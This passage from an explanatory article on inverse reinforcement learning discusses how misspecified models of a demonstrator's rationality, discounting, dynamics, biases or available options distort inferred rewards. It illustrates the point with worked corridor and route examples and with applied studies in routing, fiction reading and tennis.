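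Evidence of how the demonstrator made a decision could help with such cases. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. A record of her reasoning would show whether she had considered the cards or Bob's behavior. This works for a program whose variables are clearly labeled, but with a brain, the analyst would first have to find out what each signal represents.

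Analysts can also limit how far the planner may depart from a familiar model. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it promising to start from noisy rationality and adjust the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. The result depends on the starting point and the departures the analyst allows, which are again assumptions about the person.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Most analysts don't consider every possible planner. They choose one model, knowing that it is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is safe. Suppose the demonstrator has reward R* and chooses by a rule g, while the analyst assumes a rule f. The analyst then finds a reward R_H that satisfies

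f(R_H) = g(R*).

Skalse and Abate call the assumed rule robust to the true one if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, the demonstrator never does anything the assumed rule makes impossible, and the method works when the assumed rule is correct. Their stricter standard of equivalence requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and their looser one requires only the same optimal policies.

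"Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Skalse and Abate, 2023) concludes that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds, and maximum causal entropy lies in between. The optimality model tolerates none because it assumes that the demonstrator takes all its best actions equally often, so each pattern of behavior corresponds to one set of optimal policies. If a demonstrator departs from that assumption but still behaves in a way the model allows, the analyst will infer the wrong set of optimal policies.

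The Boltzmann model is more robust because it requires only that the most frequent action be the best one. If a demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time in every state, however bad a mistake would be, an analyst who uses the Boltzmann model and lets rewards depend on actions will identify the best actions correctly. But the analyst will also conclude that mistakes are equally bad in every state, which may be false. Under the stricter standard, the model is robust only to a wrong temperature, which just rescales the inferred reward.

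Under maximum causal entropy, even the most frequent action need not be the best one. On the earlier map with three routes, suppose that routes 1 and 2, which share a road, are each better than route 3 by 0.2, and that the driver is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1. The driver takes the shared road 55% of the time and chooses evenly between its two branches, so routes 1 and 2 get about 27% each and route 3 gets 45%. An analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy will infer that route 3, which is actually the worst, is better than each of the others by log(0.45/0.275), or about 0.49, even though the driver takes the shared road more often.

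### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The formula for soft-optimal behavior shows why. With the temperature set to 1, an analyst who assumes a discount factor γ′ when the true one is γ may return any reward of the form

r_H(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ′E[V(s′)].

We can rewrite this as

r_H(s, a) = [log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]] + (γ − γ′)E[V(s′)].

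The bracketed reward correctly explains the demonstrator. The last term is an error, and it can be arbitrarily large because V can be any function of the state. Potential shaping is harmless only under the discount factor used to construct it.

The corridor demonstrator goes right 60%, 75% and 67% of the time from states 1, 2 and 3. If the true discount factor is 0.5, the assumed one is 0.51, and V is 500 in state 3 and zero elsewhere, then the last term is −5 for every move that ends in state 3. The remaining terms are equivalent to penalties of at most 1.4 per move. An optimal agent with the true discount factor and this reward would avoid state 3, although the demonstrator usually heads there.

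Assuming the wrong dynamics causes the same problem. The error term is then γ times the difference between the averages of V(s′) under the true and assumed dynamics, and V is again unconstrained wherever the two averages can differ.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors with a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate first remove differences due to shaping and to redistributing rewards among an action's possible results, then rescale each reward to length 1 and take half the ordinary distance between them. Two rewards have distance 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward and its negative have distance 1 unless the reward makes all policies equally good. The ordinary distance alone would count a change of scale as an error, and it would be tiny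 between 0.001 and −0.001 times the same reward, even though these express opposite preferences. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

This conclusion is about the worst reward the analyst might return, and the corridor example required rewards in the hundreds. If rewards depend only on the state, the demonstrator's choices determine V up to a constant. Changing the assumed discount factor from 0.5 to 0.51 then changes the inferred reward only slightly, from (0, 0.34, 1.61) to (0, 0.33, 1.57). Assuming that rewards depend only on the state therefore limits the effect of this small error in the discount factor, but that assumption can also be wrong.

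Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also got mixed results. They constructed small biases in behavior that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but they also proved that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They tested the theory on discrete and continuous control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that it measures errors by the ordinary distance. The bound is more relevant when an analyst's assumptions already single out one reward.

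### A demonstrator that looks one step ahead

A bias can make a demonstrator easier to understand if the analyst knows about the bias. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor has the reward (0.1, 0, 1) but considers only the reward of the next state. In state 1 it stays, because 0.1 is greater than 0. In state 2 it goes right, and in state 3 it stays. The table shows what two analysts can infer from this behavior.

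| Assumed demonstrator | Conditions on the reward | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead (correct) | r₃ ≥ r₁ ≥ r₂ | (a, 0, 1), with a from 0 to 1 |
| Optimal | r₃ ≥ r₁ and 2r₁ ≥ r₂ + r₃ | (a, 0, 1), with a from ½ to 1 |

The analyst with the correct model learns the order of all three states. An optimal demonstrator with the same reward would always have gone right, so the analyst could not have told whether state 1 was better than state 2. The short-sighted demonstrator reveals which is better because it fails to walk past state 2.

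The analyst who assumes optimality concludes that state 1 is worth at least ½, but it is worth 0.1. A helper who trusted this conclusion would leave the demonstrator in state 1, where its total reward is 0.2, although walking to state 3 would give it 0.6. Building the wall between states 2 and 3 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the demonstrator would go to state 1 and stay there, as the analyst would predict. A wrong model can therefore pass a test in a new environment and still lead to bad advice.

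Simulations show the same pattern on a larger scale. In random MDPs and a driving environment, *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference that uses the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that always assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed inverse temperature of 10. Some biases made inference harder and others easier, but using the wrong model did much more damage. In one grid world, the simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and went to a nearby reward at the bottom because a better one at the top was too far away to see. The Boltzmann model could explain this path only if the bottom reward was not much lower than the top one.

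These comparisons favor the correct model more than real applications would, because the researchers gave it the type and degree of the bias. They show that knowing the bias helps, but not that anyone could learn it from the same behavior.

### Options the person didn't have

The analyst can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they can't properly evaluate a cheaper alternative. A robot that models the shopper as having compared both on their merits infers that the shopper values flashy packaging.

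In the most extreme case, an analyst can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person values three products at 3, 2 and 1, but the shop has only the last one in stock. An analyst who believes that all three were available will take the purchase as evidence that the person values that product most. The paper finds that some errors about the available options do more harm than others, so an analyst who is unsure may be able to choose the assumption that risks less harm.

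The same problem arises with travel records. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on route and activity choices, points out that analysts don't observe which routes a traveler considered. A flexible reward can absorb the effects of unavailable routes, congestion and measurement error, which then look like the traveler's preferences.

### Modeling and learning biases

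Some researchers add known biases to the demonstrator model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Evans and colleagues studied demonstrators with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to the immediate present and may lead a person to put off a task that matters to them.

For example, suppose a report takes 1 unit of effort to write and will later be worth 3 units, minus 0.01 for each day of delay. A writer who gives half weight to everything after today values writing it now at −1 + ½·3 = 0.5, but writing it tomorrow at ½(−1 + 2.99), or about 1. The writer therefore waits every day until the deadline, then writes the report. An optimal writer would start at once if the report was worth more than the effort. An analyst who assumes optimality will take each day of waiting as evidence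 that the writer doesn't care about the report, and can explain the work on the last day only as noise. Models with random errors give wrong results when such mistakes repeat, because they treat each mistake as independent.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data by learning the demonstrator model and the reward in separate steps. If the analyst knows the reward in some tasks, they can estimate the planner from behavior in those tasks and use it to infer rewards in others. Known rewards could rule out an anti-rational planner, which behavior alone can't do. The method still requires the person to plan the same way in both kinds of task. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical challenges with the two-step approach.

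### Evidence from people

Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so a good prediction shows only that the inferred reward and the assumed planner match behavior when combined. Tran and colleagues therefore argue that testing whether a method recovers preferences requires interventions or data with known parameters. They find that transportation research still has little evidence from actual interventions or transfer to new networks.

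The largest application in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economics and machine learning research, used 110 million Google Maps trips. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. This is strong evidence that the reward is useful for recommending routes, but it doesn't show whether any particular part of the reward, such as an apparent dislike of hills, describes what travelers want.

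A 2026 study shows how much an interpretation can depend on the demonstrator model. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues estimated how people value episodes of serialized fiction from chapter text and readers' decisions to continue or stop. They fixed the reward of stopping at zero, much like the anchor actions in other economic models. They predicted that free access to weaker episodes would help keep readers who are willing to pay a lot, and could increase later purchases. The model assumes that readers look ahead to future episodes. Someone who continues out of habit would therefore appear to expect something worth reading, but a price change might affect that person quite differently from a reader who does look ahead.

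### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

Analysts can also reverse the problem by assuming the reward and inferring a person's beliefs from behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They then used the directions in which players served at different scores to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances.

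Suppose a tennis player wins 65% of points after serving down the center and 60% after serving wide, but usually serves wide. If the player cares only about winning, they must overestimate the wide serve relative to the center serve. Most studies of rewards instead assume that people know the true probabilities, an assumption economists call rational expectations. The player must then enjoy wide serves enough to accept a chance of winning that is 5 percentage points lower. The same serves support either conclusion, depending on whether the analyst assumes that the player's reward or beliefs are known.

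Beliefs can remain ambiguous even when the reward is known. In the three-state corridor, a complete set of beliefs about the transitions contains twelve independent numbers, two for each state-action pair, while behavior provides only three. Anderson and colleagues therefore also had to restrict the form of the players' beliefs. Their assumption about the reward is easier to defend in tennis than in most settings, because the rules define winning. But a player with a sore shoulder may avoid a painful serve even when it offers the best chance of winning the point, and Anderson and colleagues would attribute that choice to a mistaken belief.
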